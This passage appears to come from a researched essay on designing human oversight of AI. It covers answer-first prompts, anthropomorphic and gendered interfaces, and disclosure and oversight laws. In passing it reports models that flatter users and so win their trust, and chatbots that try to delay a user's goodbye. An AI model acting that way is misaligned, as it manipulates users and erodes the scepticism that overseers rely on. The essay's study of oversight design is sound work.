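People also disliked the forcing designs, and those who already tended to reason carefully benefited most. A commentator in Communications of the ACM expects consumers to stop using systems that demand such effort, but doctors or judges may tolerate them.

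Later experiments have been less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may be least effective for the users who most need them.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that made people question an AI's work after seeing it. 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group was asked to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another was asked what would happen if an important step changed, and a third was given both prompts.

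None of the prompts worked significantly better than having no prompt. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the abstract calls this the most effective prompt, but their only significant advantage was over the group that considered changes to the plan. In an analysis that accounted for differences between people and tasks, those who looked for assumptions had lower odds of judging the AI's work correctly than those without a prompt. The experiment therefore gives designers little reason to add these questions.

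Answering before seeing the AI's advice may also have a drawback when the AI is better at the task than its user. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors diagnose cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85% overall and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. But the first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87% overall, so doctors who answered first had less time to use strong advice.

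The trial did not specifically test how doctors respond to wrong advice. When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the AI mostly helped in these cases. A hospital might still want doctors to answer first if missing the AI's rare errors would be very harmful.

The order of answers can also affect the AI. The doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into the chat, and the transcripts suggest that this influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. A second opinion is less useful if it partly repeats the first, so the AI should produce its answer before it receives the person's. These doctors also thanked and praised the AI more often, which suggests that a procedure meant to keep people's judgment independent can still make an AI feel like a colleague.

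### The appearance of an overseen system

Many people who supervise AI would like it to seem more like a colleague. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops with 12 people who had graded work in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for two exercises with 41 student answers each. Most began by grading every answer themselves, which they found slow and frustrating.

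The participants then designed an interface for the job on paper. One group gave the AI a human-like name and appearance. Another chose a penguin that danced or smiled when a good student answer appeared. Participants wanted company, more enjoyable work and a partner to discuss decisions and share responsibility with.

Faas and colleagues drew 12 design considerations from the workshops. One is that an AI's appearance and manner may meet an overseer's need for company but also affect how well they oversee it. The researchers warn of bias, overreliance and emotional attachment. For example, if the penguin's smile depended on the AI's own marks, overseers would see the AI's assessment before forming their own.

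The workshops show what overseers want, but Faas and colleagues did not compare how many errors people caught with a penguin, a human-like figure and a plain interface. Participants also proposed features more clearly related to checking, such as confidence scores and ways to sort answers so that borderline cases came first. Some removed the button for accepting each mark because it encouraged them to grade everything again.

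In a follow-up study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tracked eight tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors valued a new feature for sharing conversations with each other, so designers may be able to make oversight less lonely by connecting people, without making the AI more humanlike. The tutors still doubted that their corrections had any effect, and a friendlier interface can't fix that if the system never changes in response.

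### The case for human-like design

Supporters of human-like design argue that people need less training to use a robot with a face, gestures and a familiar way of speaking, because they already know how to deal with other people. These features may also make people more willing to cooperate with a machine or keep using it, which matters for a care robot that an older person might otherwise ignore. Georgia Tech's *People Think Robots Are Pretty Incompetent and Not Funny, New Study Says* quotes the roboticist Ayanna Howard, who thinks robots could keep people company in homes for the elderly.

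Engagement could help oversight, since a bored supervisor may stop looking for errors. But a supervisor can enjoy talking with a machine without checking what it says. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies human-like language as the most basic feature of language models that can lead people to rely on them too much. Empathy and follow-up questions can make a system seem competent and on the user's side whether or not it is.

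In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. They argue that conversations people find helpful can weaken the scepticism that oversight requires. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to choose between designs.

Both sides may overstate how much surface features matter. Overall, human-like features did not significantly increase people's trust in a financial adviser or in a chatbot tested in six countries. A sensible compromise is to keep human-like features that help people use or check a system, such as a clear spoken warning, and to require evidence for those that only make it more likeable.

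### Gender-neutral design

A company could avoid gender stereotypes by giving a machine no apparent gender. Grassini and Guidi (2026) discuss this option but did not test it. They showed 314 people a picture of either a masculine or a feminine robot. The robot's gender had no significant effect on a score that combined trust with willingness to interact and accept help.

The robot's apparent gender affected which jobs people thought it suited. For stereotypically masculine tasks such as repairing a bike, people rated the masculine robot's suitability 4.78 out of 7 and the feminine robot's 4.29. The feminine robot had no such advantage for stereotypically feminine tasks such as childcare. A neutral robot might avoid the feminine robot's disadvantage, but only if people saw it as neutral.

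A neutral voice often doesn't make a robot seem genderless. In research that Georgia Tech describes, some robots greeted people with "Hi" in a neutral voice. Most participants gave these robots a gender anyway, and "male" was the most common choice, followed by "neutral" and then "female". If a company replaces a feminine voice with a neutral one, many users may therefore think of the machine as male.

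Howard, who led that research, concludes that developers should let users decide. This would stop a company from imposing one stereotype on everyone, although users could still choose voices that fit their own stereotypes. Grassini and Guidi suggest that designers could instead combine a gendered appearance with a personality that doesn't fit the stereotype. In their experiment, such robots scored about 2.2 out of 5 for human likeness, compared with about 2.4 for robots whose appearance and personality matched. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and participants judged only pictures and short descriptions.

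None of these studies tested whether a neutral presentation helps people reject wrong advice. The better argument for neutral presentation is fairness, because gender labels changed how often people cooperated with AI partners in Bazazi's game.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules on oversight and disclosure. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include some used to grade students. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. Article 14 doesn't require or forbid giving a system a face, a voice or a gender.

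The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in many cases until December 2027, so some companies may not have to comply yet.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. The duty doesn't apply where this is already obvious, as it was to nearly everyone in their experiment. A notice could matter more on the phone, where people may mistake a lifelike synthetic voice for a person.

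In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with users. Providers would have to state clearly that users are talking to an AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companion services would also have to offer an easy way to leave and could not stop users from leaving, which addresses chatbots that try to delay a goodbye. The final rules may differ.

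Some US states regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them every three hours that it isn't human and suggest a break. Neither law sets rules for how a chatbot looks or sounds.

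None of these rules has been proven to make people better at catching or rejecting a machine's errors. The disclosure rules aim to stop users from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but a user who knows it is a chatbot can still accept its bad advice. The European oversight duty addresses the problem more directly, but Faas and colleagues point out that requiring oversight doesn't make it effective. A person who routinely approves every output may satisfy a procedure without checking anything.

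Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests. They want developers to design agents with the overseer's attention in mind, and employers to train and rotate staff. Regulators could check whether such measures work by planting errors, as experimenters do.
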